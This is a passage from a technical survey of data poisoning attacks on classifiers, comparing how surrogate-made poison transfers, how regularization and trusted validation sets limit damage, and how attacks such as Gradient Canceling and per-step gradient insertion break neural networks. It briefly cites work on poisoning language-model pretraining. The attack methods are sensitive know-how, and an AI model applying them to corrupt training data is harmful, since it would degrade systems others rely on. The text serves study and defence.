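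Gradient alignment cannot explain this asymmetry by itself, because the cosine between two gradients is the same whichever model is the surrogate. The linear models were also at least as easy to damage directly as the network, so if alignment had determined the outcome, the network's poison should have hurt them at least as much as theirs hurt the network. Differences between training samples cannot explain the asymmetry either, because this attacker knew the victim's training set and lacked only its learning algorithm. Perhaps gradient ascent on the network stopped at weak local maxima, or at maxima that other models do not share.

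Muñoz-González and colleagues also attacked a convolutional network (CNN), which applies the same small filters across a whole image. It had more than 450,000 weights and was trained on 1,000 images to distinguish the digits 1, 5 and 6. Adding ten poison points, just under 1% of the training set, barely raised its error. Ten poison points raised logistic regression's error from 2% to 4.3%, while random label flips raised it only to 2.1%. Poison made on logistic regression had no effect on the CNN, and poison made on the CNN affected logistic regression no more than random flips did. The digits altered to poison the CNN looked the same as the originals, so they were little more than mislabelled copies when used to train a linear model.

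They called this a proof of concept. It is weak evidence of robustness because the direct attack on the CNN could have failed for reasons unrelated to the victim model.

### The network and forest columns of 2019

The transfer matrices of Demontis and colleagues include five victims that never served as poisoning surrogates. Two are networks with two hidden layers of 200 neurons, one without weight decay and one with it (0.01 on digits, 0.001 on faces). Two are random forests of 100 trees, one with unlimited tree depth and one with a maximum depth of 6. The fifth is a CNN.

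The table gives the mean error, in percent, of the neural network and random forest victims over the same eight linear and kernel surrogates as before. Where a row has two values, the less constrained model comes first. The author calculated the means from the published matrices, and they have not been tested for significance.

| Victim | MNIST, clean | MNIST, 5% poison | MNIST, 20% poison | LFW, clean | LFW, 5% poison | LFW, 20% poison |
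|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, without / with weight decay | 4 / 4 | 5 / 5 | 8 / 7 | 16 / 17 | 20 / 20 | 29 / 29 |
| Forest, unlimited / depth 6 | 5 / 5 | 5 / 5 | 5 / 5 | 21 / 22 | 23 / 23 | 27 / 27 |
| CNN | 4 | 5 | 7 | 26 | 29 | 35 |

On digits, poisoning hardly affects the random forests. No surrogate raises either forest's error above 6%, even at 20% poisoning. The neural networks lose 3 or 4 percentage points of accuracy on average, less than any linear victim loses at either level of regularization.

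The networks look much less robust on faces. At 20% poison their error is 29%, compared with 28% to 30% for the strongly regularized linear victims and 26% for the strongly regularized RBF SVM. The forests' error rises by only 5 or 6 points, but they start from a clean error of more than 20%. A forest therefore has no advantage on these faces over the strongly regularized RBF SVM, which is more accurate without an attack and about as accurate with one.

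Weight decay makes almost no difference to the networks. Before rounding, the two averages differ by half a point on digits and a tenth of a point on faces. On digits at 20% poison, the network without weight decay has the higher error for four surrogates, the lower error for one, and the same error for three. On faces, it has the higher error for two, the lower for one, and the same for five. Limiting tree depth has no visible benefit either. Neither learner therefore gets the protection from transferred poison that a penalty gives linear models, at least for the single pair of settings tested for each.

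The two networks may still differ in vulnerability. In the evasion experiments on digits at distance 1, weight decay clearly protected a smaller network against white-box attacks. That protection disappeared under attacks from the ten surrogates, which averaged 8% without weight decay and 9% with it. Transferred poisoning attacks could hide a difference in the same way. A white-box poisoning attack on the networks would reveal it, but Demontis and colleagues did not run one.

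Forests also show that robustness to one kind of attack implies little about robustness to another. In those evasion experiments, transferred attacks at distance 1 gave the forests errors of 43% to 54%, compared with at most 28% for any other victim. Demontis and colleagues traced this to the thresholds at which trees split. One tree classified a digit as an 8 if a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. A poisoner cannot exploit this weakness because they cannot change the test image.

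### Spare capacity or unsuitable poison

Demontis and colleagues describe it as surprising that the random forests are robust, and that the neural networks are too when the surrogate is a strongly regularized linear model. They suggest that these victims have enough capacity to fit outlying points without changing how they classify the rest. A deep tree can put a mislabelled point in a leaf of its own, whereas a linear classifier has only one boundary, so changing it to fit that point affects every other prediction.

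The results on digits partly support this. Poison from the strongly regularized logistic and ridge surrogates, which does the most harm to linear victims, leaves both networks at 4% or 5% error. Poison from the weakly regularized SVM raises their error to 12% and 10%. The SVM poison stays close to the original digits. A slightly altered 8 labelled as a 9 sits among real 8s, and a model that fits it is likely to get some of its neighbours wrong. A heavily altered digit lies further from the real data and should be easier to fit separately.

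Other results fit this explanation less well. The strongly regularized RBF surrogate also produces visibly altered digits, but its poison raises the networks' errors to 10% and 11%. On faces, the strongly regularized logistic surrogate is among the most harmful to both networks, with an error of 33%, although a network of this size should have at least as much spare capacity with 300 training images as with 500. The shallower forest's result is also hard to explain. A tree of depth 6 has at most 64 leaves, too few to isolate 125 poison points one by one, yet this forest does as well on digits as the one with unlimited depth. It may need only a few leaves if the poison points resemble each other.

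The other possibility is that nobody designed the poison to attack a network or a forest. In 2019, Demontis and colleagues considered efficient availability attacks on networks an open problem. Gradient attacks cannot target a forest directly, because its output changes in jumps, and the team knew of no other poisoning attack on forests. If the surrogates' gradients pointed in directions that matter little to a network, the matrices would look the same whether or not networks were robust.

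On digits, the weakly regularized RBF SVM looked robust until the poison came from a matching surrogate. The table has no row for surrogates that match the neural networks, so the networks may also be less robust than they look.

Both explanations could be true. Spare capacity may explain why poison made for linear models fails on networks, but it does not guarantee protection against poison made for networks. Testing whether it protects against such poison requires attacks that work on networks.

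### Stronger attacks on networks

*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) develops such an attack, called total gradient descent ascent (TGDA). The attacker trains a second network that turns ordinary training images into poison, thousands at a time, instead of optimizing each point separately. The poisoned images keep their correct labels. The attack alternates between updating this generator and training the victim, and each generator update accounts for how the victim's weights would respond. The victim then trains from scratch on the clean and poisoned images together.

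*Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) uses a different attack, called Gradient Canceling. The attacker first corrupts a trained model's weights until it performs badly, then searches for poisoned data that makes the training gradient zero at those weights, so that training on the clean and poisoned data together can converge to them.

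Both attacks assume the attacker knows the victim's architecture and training data. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points on all ten MNIST digits. The poison equals 3% of the clean training set, or slightly less than 3% of the set after poisoning.

| Attack | Logistic regression | Three-layer network | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flips | 1.52 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Back-gradient | 2.53 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
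| TGDA | 2.79 | 1.50 | 1.11 |
| Gradient Canceling, clipped | 11.28 | 3.25 | 5.87 |
| Gradient Canceling, unclipped | 22.97 | 6.10 | 9.55 |

In the clipped version, the attacker keeps the poison within the range of the clean data, so this version is fairer to compare with the 2019 attack, which also bounds pixel values.

Label flips give the best evidence that neural networks have spare capacity. When Lu and colleagues added as many mislabelled images as there were clean ones, the three-layer network lost 0.1 points of accuracy and the CNN lost 0.07. Networks can evidently absorb a large number of wrong labels if nobody has optimized the mislabelled images.

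Neural networks are less robust to poison made for them. With the same amount of poison, the CNN lost 0.09 percentage points of accuracy under the back-gradient attack and 5.87 under clipped Gradient Canceling. Much of the robustness in the earlier results was therefore due to weak attacks. The back-gradient attack had done more damage in its original tests, but those used small training sets. Lu and colleagues found that two older attacks, including back-gradient, became less effective as the training set grew, even with the share of poison held at 3%.

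Logistic regression still loses the most in every row, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. For TGDA, the order reverses if damage is measured relative to each model's clean error, which the attack multiplies by 1.4 for logistic regression, 1.8 for the three-layer network and 2.3 for the CNN. For Gradient Canceling, the attacker's target weights for logistic regression could lie further from the clean weights than those for the networks. The logistic regression target had lost 71 points of accuracy, compared with 20 for the three-layer network and 25 for the CNN. With 3% unclipped poison, the attack achieved 30% to 39% of the intended damage on all three models, so much of the difference comes from the choice of target.

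Lu and colleagues concluded from the weaker attacks that the CNN was more robust than the three-layer network, but under Gradient Canceling the CNN loses more accuracy. When Lu and colleagues halved the target weights, which makes the weights easier to reach without changing the target model's accuracy, the three-layer network's accuracy loss rose from 6.10 to 9.29 points.

Poisoning also harms larger networks trained on harder images. ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, classifies CIFAR-10 photographs with 95% accuracy. Again with 3% poison, TGDA lowered that accuracy by 5.5 points and unclipped Gradient Canceling lowered it by 13.7.

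#### What a linear surrogate misses

Lu and colleagues also tested transfer with TGDA, which is directly relevant to the 2019 matrices. The table gives the accuracy loss in percentage points, with surrogates in rows and victims in columns.

| Surrogate | Logistic regression | Three-layer network | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.79 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Three-layer network | 0.13 | 1.50 | 0.62 |
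| CNN | 3.22 | 1.47 | 1.11 |

Poison made on logistic regression lowers the three-layer network's accuracy by 0.12 points, less than a tenth of the drop caused by poison made on the network itself. A tester with only a linear surrogate would have concluded that this network was almost immune. The 2019 columns use only linear and kernel surrogates, so they may also understate how vulnerable networks are. The size of the error could differ, because TGDA keeps correct labels and the 2019 attack flips them.

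The CNN is the best or very nearly the best surrogate for all three victims. Its poison harms logistic regression more than the white-box attack does. This reverses the 2017 result, in which CNN poison was no better than random flips against logistic regression, and suggests that the earlier failure came from the attack. It also goes against the idea that simpler surrogates transfer better, although it comes from one attack on one dataset.

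#### Poison that changes during training

All the attacks described so far fix the poison before the victim trains. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) considers a much more powerful attacker, who reads the victim's current weights at every training step, computes a harmful gradient, and searches for valid images and labels that produce a similar gradient. These images are added to the next training batch.

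With 1% poison in each batch, training diverged in three of four runs of a CNN on CIFAR-10. When this attack succeeds, accuracy can fall to that of random guessing. According to Bouaziz and colleagues, no earlier data poisoning attack had made a neural network completely useless.

The outcome depended heavily on the training algorithm. The runs that diverged used plain stochastic gradient descent. With Adam, which rescales each update, 1% poison reduced the CNN's best validation accuracy only from 67.1% to 66.3%. With 20% poison it was still 62.1%, although the network took 22 epochs to reach its best result instead of 4. The architecture and data were the same, so neither model complexity nor training set size explains the difference.

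Few real attackers could observe a victim's weights during training. Bouaziz and colleagues leave estimating those weights with a surrogate to future work.

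## Experiments that vary the victim's regularization under direct attack

The 2019 transfer experiments compared two penalties for each learner and kept both fixed regardless of how much poison the attacker added. Other researchers have attacked victims with a wider range of penalties, including some that change in response to the poison. Their attacks are white-box, except for one in which the attacker lacks only the training data. Changing the penalty while keeping the learner and the data the same isolates the effect of the victim's regularization. However, these experiments do not measure transfer from a surrogate to a victim with a different penalty.

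### Feature selection with a fixed penalty

In *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015) attacked three linear learners used to select the most useful features in a dataset. All three minimize squared error plus a penalty. Ridge penalizes the sum of the squared weights (L2). LASSO penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values (L1), which sets many weights to exactly zero, dropping those features. The elastic net combines the two penalties, here in equal parts.

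The task was to detect malicious PDF files from how often each of 114 keywords appears in a file's structure. Xiao and colleagues capped the counts at 20, because an attacker who could repeat a keyword any number of times would have unlimited influence on training. Each of the five runs used 300 training files and 5,000 test files, and the attacker added up to 75 poison points, or 20% of the final training set. Each learner used the value of $\lambda$ that worked best for it, and this value stayed fixed as the attacker added more poison points.

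At 20% poison, LASSO's error had risen from 2% to 20%. Ridge and the elastic net did slightly better. Copies of training files with flipped labels did much less damage than the optimized points.

A smaller attack was enough to disrupt the choice of features. Xiao and colleagues measured this with Kuncheva's consistency index, which compares two sets of $k$ features, chosen from $d$, that have $r$ features in common:

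$$I = \frac{rd - k^2}{k(d-k)}.$$

The index is 1 for identical sets and averages 0 for sets chosen at random. With $d = 114$ and $k = 30$, a value of 0 means the sets share about 8 features. With less than 5% poison, the features LASSO chose overlapped with its original choice barely more than a random set would.

Xiao and colleagues suggest that ridge held up better because it spreads the weight over more features, so each training point has less effect on how the features are ranked. Their gradient formula points to another reason. The matrix that determines how far the weights move when a poison point moves contains an extra $\lambda$ for ridge, half that for the elastic net and nothing for LASSO, because an L1 penalty has the same slope at every positive weight and so adds no curvature to the training objective.

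An L1 penalty protects the victim in a different way, by keeping a weight at zero until the data pull on it hard enough. In the two-feature ridge example, the author's calculation with an L1 penalty $\lambda(|w_1| + |w_2|)$ and half the summed squared error gives these weights after $m$ copies of the poison point $(0, 3)$:

$$w = \left(\frac{100-\lambda}{100},\; \frac{\max(0,\,3m-\lambda)}{1+9m}\right).$$

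With a penalty of $\lambda = 3$, one copy of the poisoning point leaves the direction of the weights unchanged, two copies turn it by 9.2 degrees and eleven copies turn it by 17.2 degrees. Without a penalty, the corresponding angles are 16.7, 17.5 and 18.3 degrees, so the penalty prevents all of the rotation caused by one copy but very little of that caused by eleven.

Xiao and colleagues also optimized poison on a separate set of 300 files, using the victim's own learner. This poison did about as much damage as poison optimized on the victim's training files. The result agrees with the 2019 matrices, where a poisoner lost little if only the training sample differed, but it does not hold for every dataset. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (2020) proves that some LASSO problems are highly vulnerable to an attacker who sees the training data and,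 with high probability, secure against one who does not. In these problems, a few poison points can make LASSO select an unstable feature, but the attacker needs the data to identify that feature.

Xiao and colleagues concluded that attackers could completely control the selected features with a small fraction of poison, especially when the penalty favours small feature sets. They compared kinds of penalty, but tested only one $\lambda$ per learner and no unregularized victim, so their results cannot show whether a larger penalty would have helped.

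### Choosing the penalty on trusted data

A defender who tunes $\lambda$ might choose a different value once the training data is poisoned. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues argue in *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (2020) that experiments with a fixed $\lambda$ therefore make regularization look less useful than it is. They continued this work in *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters* (2021) and *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023).

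Their defender keeps a small validation set of trusted examples, which the attacker cannot alter, and chooses the $\lambda$ that gives the lowest loss on it. The attacker knows everything about the victim, including the trusted examples, and tries to raise the same loss. This adds a second decision to the upper level of the poisoning problem:

$$\min_{\lambda}\;\max_{P}\; L\big(D_{\text{val}},\, w^{*}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^{*} \in \arg\min_{w}\; \mathcal{L}\big(D_{\text{tr}} \cup P,\, \lambda,\, w\big).$$

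They solve it approximately with back-gradient optimization, which here gives the gradient for $\lambda$ as well as for the poison points. In each round, they move the poison points to raise the validation loss and $\lambda$ to lower it, then retrain the model. They usually run 100 to 200 rounds.

The formula assumes the defender fixes $\lambda$ before the attacker chooses the poison. A real defender can tune $\lambda$ after the poison arrives, which is at least as good for the defender if both sides optimize perfectly. The procedure does not guarantee that either side does so, so its results are estimates of the worst case, not bounds on it.

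A small example shows why the best penalty depends on the poison. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues trained a logistic regression on 32 points in two dimensions and added one poison point. Without regularization, the point could turn the decision boundary a long way, but with a strong penalty the boundary hardly moved wherever they put the point. They then searched for the $\lambda$ with the lowest validation error at each position of the point. The best $\lambda$ was much larger in the regions where the point could do the most harm.

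### Logistic regression with four penalties

The 2020 and 2021 papers used the same three tasks, while the 2023 paper used larger training sets and much more poison.

| | 2020 and 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Digits 0 and 8 (MNIST); T-shirts and pullovers (Fashion-MNIST); dogs and fish (ImageNet) | Digits 0 and 8 (MNIST); trousers and pullovers (Fashion-MNIST); aeroplanes and frogs (CIFAR-10) |
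| Training points | 512 | 5,000 |
| Trusted validation points | 171 | 500, or 1,000 for CIFAR-10 |
| Largest number of poison points | 85 (16.6%) | 1,750 (35%) |

Fashion-MNIST contains small grey-scale pictures of clothes. For the ImageNet photographs, the inputs were 2,048 features computed by a trained neural network, not pixels. In all three papers, the poison replaced clean training points instead of adding to them, and the results are averages over ten random splits.

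Carnerero-Cano and colleagues write the L2 penalty as $\tfrac{e^{\lambda}}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$, so their $\lambda$ is the logarithm of the penalty's weight. The figures below give the weight itself, $e^{\lambda}$. Gradient descent would diverge with the training steps they report unless this weight is relative to the sum of the losses, in which case a weight of 200 corresponds to $C = 0.005$.

The experiments compared four ways of setting the penalty. The first was a very small weight, about 0.0003. The second was a very large one, which according to the 2020 paper was 200 for digits, 400 for clothes and 3,000 for photographs. The third was chosen by five-fold cross-validation on clean data, which splits the data into five parts and tests a model on each part after training it on the other four. The fourth was learned on the trusted set during the attack. The table summarizes the 2021 results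 for logistic regression, which were similar on all three tasks.

| Penalty | Without an attack | As poison increases to 16.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Very small | Lower error than with the very large penalty | Error rises sharply |
| Tuned on clean data | Low error | Error rises sharply |
| Very large | Underfits, with clearly higher error | Error rises only slightly |
| Learned on trusted data | As accurate as the penalty tuned on clean data | Error rises much less, then levels off near that of the very large penalty |

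Tuning on clean data failed because it favoured weak regularization. The search covered regularization weights up to about 2.7, and larger ones did not improve accuracy on clean data. On digits, the clean-tuned penalty was therefore at least 70 times smaller than the very large penalty. A defender who tunes once, before any attack, has no reason to choose the stronger penalty.

The learned penalty rose with the poisoning fraction on every task, while the norm of the model's weights fell. Its main advantage over a permanently large penalty came with little or no poison. In the 2020 results, the learned penalty gave a lower false negative rate than the very large one up to about 2% poison on digits, 2.5% on clothes and 3% on photographs. Beyond that, the two followed similar patterns. False positives were less regular. The learned penalty gave fewer on digits up to 15% poison, but on clothes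 it gave fewer only below about 5% and again at about 15%.

The stable error under the very large penalty is surprising given the 2019 results. Relative to the average loss, the weight of 200 on digits is about twice the penalty of the strongly regularized logistic regression that Demontis and colleagues attacked, yet their victim's error reached 15% at 10% poison and 28% at 20%. The results may differ because zeros and eights are easier to tell apart than eights and nines. Demontis and colleagues also optimized their poison points one at a time, while Carnerero-Cano and colleagues optimized them in batches of 17. If the batch attack works badly on strongly regularized models, the flat error curve overstates their robustness, as the white-box results for the strongly regularized SVM did in 2019. Poison transferred from another surrogate would have tested this, but none of the three papers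 includes it.

### Larger attacks and L1 penalties

With up to 35% poison, the 2023 experiments gave the same general ranking. Error increased greatly for victims with no penalty or one tuned on clean data. A large L2 penalty (a weight of 1,000 for the digits and clothes and 10,000 for CIFAR-10) limited the increase but made the victims underfit clean data, most clearly on CIFAR-10. As the poison increased, the learned weight rose and then levelled off, so raising the penalty compensated for the attack only up to a point.

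The unregularized logistic regressions in these experiments were still partly regularized by their training. They started with all weights at zero and trained for between 140 and 500 steps, and stopping early keeps weights small, as a penalty does. The attacks might have done more damage to fully trained models without a penalty.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also repeated the logistic regression experiments with an L1 penalty, which had done worst in the PDF experiments. When the defender learned the penalty's strength on trusted data, the L1 penalty reduced the damage about as much as an L2 penalty did. This suggests that LASSO's poor result in 2015 was partly due to its fixed $\lambda$. The comparison is indirect, because the 2015 victims minimized squared error on PDF files, while the victims here minimized logistic loss on images.

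Even with regularization, poisoning changed which features had the largest weights. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues computed the same consistency index for these features, such as the top 20, 40 and 80 pixels on digits. Under every penalty, the index fell as the amount of poison increased. Regularization slowed the fall, and a large L2 penalty preserved the original features better than a large L1 penalty. The index for the learned penalty was usually between those for no penalty and a large one. This makes sense because the defender chose the penalty to lower the validation loss, which does not require keeping the same features. A model can therefore keep most of its accuracy while its ranking of features changes, which matters to anyone who uses the weights to explain its decisions.

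### Deep networks under direct attack

In the 2019 matrices, weight decay made almost no difference to how much transferred poison harmed neural networks. Demontis and colleagues did not attack those networks directly. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues ran direct attacks, but on different networks.

The 2020 network had two hidden layers and 266,433 parameters, and classified the ImageNet features. With a very small penalty, its error rose to 12% at 16.6% poison. With a penalty weight of 40 on every layer, its error stayed almost constant. When the defender learned a separate penalty weight for each layer, the error rose moderately and levelled off at about 10% poison. Without an attack, this last network had the lowest error of the three.

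The 2023 paper reports the same pattern on digits, clothes and CIFAR-10, using networks with 25,393 parameters for the first two tasks and 198,785 for the third. Regularization reduced the damage more for these networks than for logistic regression. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues attribute this to the networks' greater capacity, which gives an attacker more ways to change the decision boundary. Demontis and colleagues suggest that spare capacity protects networks, but their suggestion concerns poison made for other models, so the two claims are compatible.

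When each layer had its own penalty, the learned weights rose faster in the second hidden layer and the output layer than in the first hidden layer. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues take this as a sign that later layers are more vulnerable to poisoning. Using one penalty for the whole network gave very similar test errors, so a defender would gain little from separate penalties.

### The cost of a trusted set

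The learned penalty depends on examples that the defender can identify as clean. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues think this is often realistic, for instance when a defender can vouch for a few of the sources. But their trusted sets are not very small. The trusted set is a third the size of the training set in the earlier papers (171 points) and a tenth or a fifth in the 2023 paper.

A defender with that many clean examples could also train only on them. In the 2019 experiments, linear classifiers trained on 500 clean images told eights from nines with an error of 4% or 5%. A model trained only on trusted data would be immune to poison in the rest, but none of the three papers compares the learned penalty with such a model. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues acknowledge that more specialized methods could make better use of the trusted points, but they aimed to show that ordinary tuning already helps.

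A larger trusted validation set does not always help the defender, because in these experiments the attacker can see it too. Poison tuned on few validation examples tends to overfit them and does less harm to new data. With a learned penalty, a smaller validation set gave lower test error on digits and clothes, but a larger one gave lower error on CIFAR-10. If the attacker could not see the validation set, a larger one might favour the defender more clearly.

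Without trusted data, most defenders would tune $\lambda$ by cross-validation on whatever data they have. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues point out that the validation folds would then contain poison as well as the training folds. If the poison points resemble each other, a weakly regularized model that has fitted some of them will also do well on the others, so cross-validation could select a weaker penalty. The three papers do not test this case. Their victim, tuned on clean data, represents a defender who chose $\lambda$ before the attack. A defender who tunes on poisoned data might do better or worse.

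### Strong regularization and data filters

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, attacked linear SVMs whose defenders removed the most unusual 5% of each class from the training data. The researchers tested five filters, including ones that removed points far from the average of their class, far from their nearest neighbours, or with a high loss under a model trained on all the data. Poison equal to 3% of the clean data raised error from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam dataset and from 12% to 29% on film reviews, whichever filter the defender used.

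These victims were not weakly regularized by the standards of the 2019 experiments. On the Enron emails, cross-validation on clean data gave $\lambda = 0.09$, which corresponds to $C \approx 0.003$ for 4,137 emails. Word counts and pixel values have different scales, so the same $C$ does not imply equally strong regularization. Still, a low $C$ does not guarantee robustness.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang warn that increasing regularization can make the defender more vulnerable, because the model becomes less able to fit the small fraction of poison. This happened in the two-feature ridge example, where the penalty stopped helping at eleven copies of the poison point $(0, 3)$. Poison farther out needs fewer copies, and at $(0, 10)$ one was enough.

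Repeated copies are also a realistic attack. For SVMs and logistic regression, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang proved that copies of two points, one from each class, can produce any weights that a more varied poison set of the same size could produce. The proof allows fractional copies and assumes that the filter accepts points in a fixed, convex region for each class. Copies also help the attacker avoid detection, because each copy has close neighbours, which makes it look normal to some filters.

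Carnerero-Cano and colleagues describe the warning somewhat differently, as a finding that stronger regularization can make outlier detectors less effective. That could happen with a filter based on training loss, because a strongly regularized model fits many clean points poorly, so a poison point with a high loss stands out less. They add that the two sets of results are not directly comparable. Their attacker does not have to pass a filter, and their defender has trusted data, which the defender in the 2018 study lacks. Neither study tests a learned penalty together with a filter, so it is unclear whether a defender who uses both would gain from each.

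### Surrogates for a victim that retunes

A learned penalty makes the victim harder to predict for an attacker who relies on a surrogate. Demontis and colleagues advised poisoners to estimate the victim's regularization and match it. But an estimate made before the attack may be out of date by the time the victim trains on the poison, because the poison gives the defender a reason to raise the penalty.

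The 2019 matrices suggest how badly an attacker could misjudge the damage. Suppose a logistic regression on digits has $C = 10$ before the attack, and its defender then retunes it to $C = 0.01$ on trusted data. At 20% poison, an attacker who matched the original setting would expect an error of 32%, but the retuned victim's error would be 8%. A surrogate with $C = 0.01$ would serve the attacker better whether or not the victim changed. This calculation assumes that the defender would make the same change in response to either kind of poison, which these experiments did not test.

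An attacker could instead build a surrogate that retunes its penalty by solving the min-max problem on substitute data. The attacker would have to guess how the defender tunes and also find a substitute for the trusted set. If the defender tunes by cross-validation on poisoned data, the defender's penalty may fall instead of rising, and a surrogate that raises its penalty would then match the victim less well than one with a fixed penalty.

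## Later theory and dataset studies of linear learners

Most of the experiments described so far varied the victim's regularization penalty and kept its features and task fixed. Later studies of linear learners varied the number of features, the dataset or the attacker's goal. They are not about transfer, but they help show how well regularization and complexity predict poisoning damage outside the settings tested in 2019.

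### The number of parameters

*The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) measures complexity by the number of parameters $D$ in a linear or logistic regression. The training set has $H$ honest examples and $P$ poison points, whose features the attacker can choose freely.

Under ordinary training, one such point can make the model learn any weights the attacker chooses. In linear regression, a point with features $x$ and label $y$ contributes the gradient $(w^\top x - y)\,x$. Suppose the gradients from the clean data add up to $-g$ at the attacker's chosen weights $w$. The attacker submits $x = g$ with the label $w^\top g - 1$, which contributes exactly $g$, so the total gradient is zero and training stops at $w$. Bounds on the feature values prevent this.

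Hoang therefore defends the victim by combining the examples' gradients, at each step of gradient descent, in a way that limits the influence of any one of them. One such method, the clipped mean, shortens long gradients before averaging all the gradients. Another, the geometric median, uses the point with the smallest total distance to all the gradients.

The theorem assumes no regularization and isotropic honest features, meaning that their distribution looks the same in every direction. It also requires $D \ge 1{,}024$ and $H \ge 6{,}272\,D\ln D$. If, in addition,

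$$D \ge 169\,\frac{H^2}{P^2},$$

then for any target weights there is, with probability at least $1 - 2/D$, a poison set that makes them a stationary point. Training that reaches those weights stays there, although the theorem does not show that training reaches them.

The proof relies on the fact that, in high dimensions, each honest gradient is parallel to its example's features and so points in a nearly random direction, carrying little information about the right weights. When every honest gradient is scaled to length 1, their average has an expected length of at most $12/\sqrt{D}$, and the sum of all $H$ has a length of roughly $12H/\sqrt{D}$. The attacker adds $P$ points whose gradient is zero at the target weights. These points keep the geometric median at zero as long as the honest sum has length at most $P$, which gives a threshold of the same form as the theorem's. In linear regression,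 the attacker can draw the poison's features from the honest distribution and change only the labels.

At one poison point per 100 honest examples, the threshold is about 1.7 million parameters, and the proof requires about 150 billion honest examples at that size. The proof does not cover the 2019 experiments on digits. With 125 poison points and 500 clean images, the threshold would be 2,704 parameters, but those linear classifiers have only 784 weights. The proof also requires far more than 500 images.

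#### U-shaped error curves

Hoang's experiments use smaller models. In the synthetic ones, 5,000 honest examples have features of decreasing importance, and the victim trains on only the first $d$ features. As $d$ grows, the error falls and then rises, until it exceeds that of a model with all its weights at zero. In linear regression with a defence that discards the most extreme gradient values, two poison points added to the 5,000 honest examples do great harm. The best $d$ falls as the number of poison points rises. In logistic regression, some of the rise in error is not due to poisoning, because that model overfits even without it.

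For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Hoang replaced the pixels with $d$ random features, each a sigmoid of a random weighted sum of pixels, and trained a linear classifier on them. The validation loss was again U-shaped in the number of parameters, and large models performed very poorly when 1% or less of the data was poisoned.

These attacks are more powerful than ordinary poisoning because the attacker inserts harmful gradients at every training step instead of choosing images before training starts. This attacker is closer to the one in Bouaziz and colleagues than to the one in Demontis and colleagues. The random features also lie between 0 and 1, so there may be no image that would produce the inserted gradients. The curves support the idea that more features give an attacker more to exploit, but they probably underestimate how much poison an attacker needs.

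#### What a penalty could add

None of this tests regularization. Hoang discusses it only informally, for a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$. To hold the model at $w$, the poison must also balance the penalty's gradient, $\lambda w$. The defence limits the norm of the combined gradient, so the penalty can rule out weights with a norm above about $1/\lambda$, but it barely affects weights with much smaller norms.

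That does little to protect a classifier, because an attacker can aim for a short weight vector that points the wrong way. Ridge also loses its main advantage on isotropic data, because the clean data vary equally in every direction.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) include a ridge penalty in part of their analysis in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*. They mainly study how a language model's quality declines as the share of poison grows, but they also solve a regression model exactly. Each example in the regression model involves a single feature, and the ratio of features to examples is $\phi$. Clean examples occasionally have very large values, so the victim truncates these values at $\tau$. A poison point has ordinary features and a label that is wrong by an amount proportional to $\tau$.

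For a small poisoning fraction $\varepsilon$ and a large $\tau$, poisoning raises the expected squared error by approximately

$$K\,\varepsilon\,\tau^2, \qquad K \propto \phi\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1}{\big(\varrho + \phi\,(Q+1)\big)^2}\right],$$

where $\varrho$ is the penalty and $Q$ measures how much clean data shares the poisoned feature. $K$ falls as the penalty rises. With $\phi = 1$, raising $\varrho$ from 0 to 1 cuts the damage to a quarter on a feature with no clean data, but only by 17% on a feature with $Q = 9$. This agrees with the leverage argument for ridge, since the penalty helps most where clean evidence is scarce.

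The penalty changes the constant $K$ but not the growth with $\varepsilon$ and $\tau$. Halder and colleagues measure the damage against a clean model with the same penalty, so the result excludes any accuracy the model loses on clean data because of the penalty.

### Differences between datasets

A victim's data can affect the damage from poisoning more than its settings do. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran four published attacks on linear SVMs and logistic regressions. The attacker knew everything about the victim, which had no defence, and added poison equal to 3% of the clean data. The four attacks usually did similar damage on any one dataset, but the damage differed greatly between datasets.

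The table gives the largest increase in error that any attack caused, in percentage points. Adult contains census records, Dogfish contains photographs of dogs and fish, and Enron contains emails. Filtered Enron leaves out the 3% of emails closest to the clean decision boundary.

| Dataset | Clean error, SVM | Increase, SVM | Increase, logistic | Sep/SD, SVM | Sep/Size, SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
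| MNIST 1–7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 1.8 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6–9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 2.3 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 2.5 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4–9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 5.8 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 6.8 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Filtered Enron | 0.2% | 33.1 | 33.0 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

Clean error is a poor predictor of vulnerability. Poisoning raises the SVM's error most on Filtered Enron, which has the lowest clean error in the table, and only slightly on Adult, which has by far the highest.

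#### Separation, spread and room for poison

The last two columns come from the clean model's scores for the data. Sep is the distance between the average scores of the two classes, and SD is the spread of scores within a class. Size is the range of scores that a poison point could have within the permitted feature values. A dataset should resist poisoning if Sep is large relative to both SD and Size.

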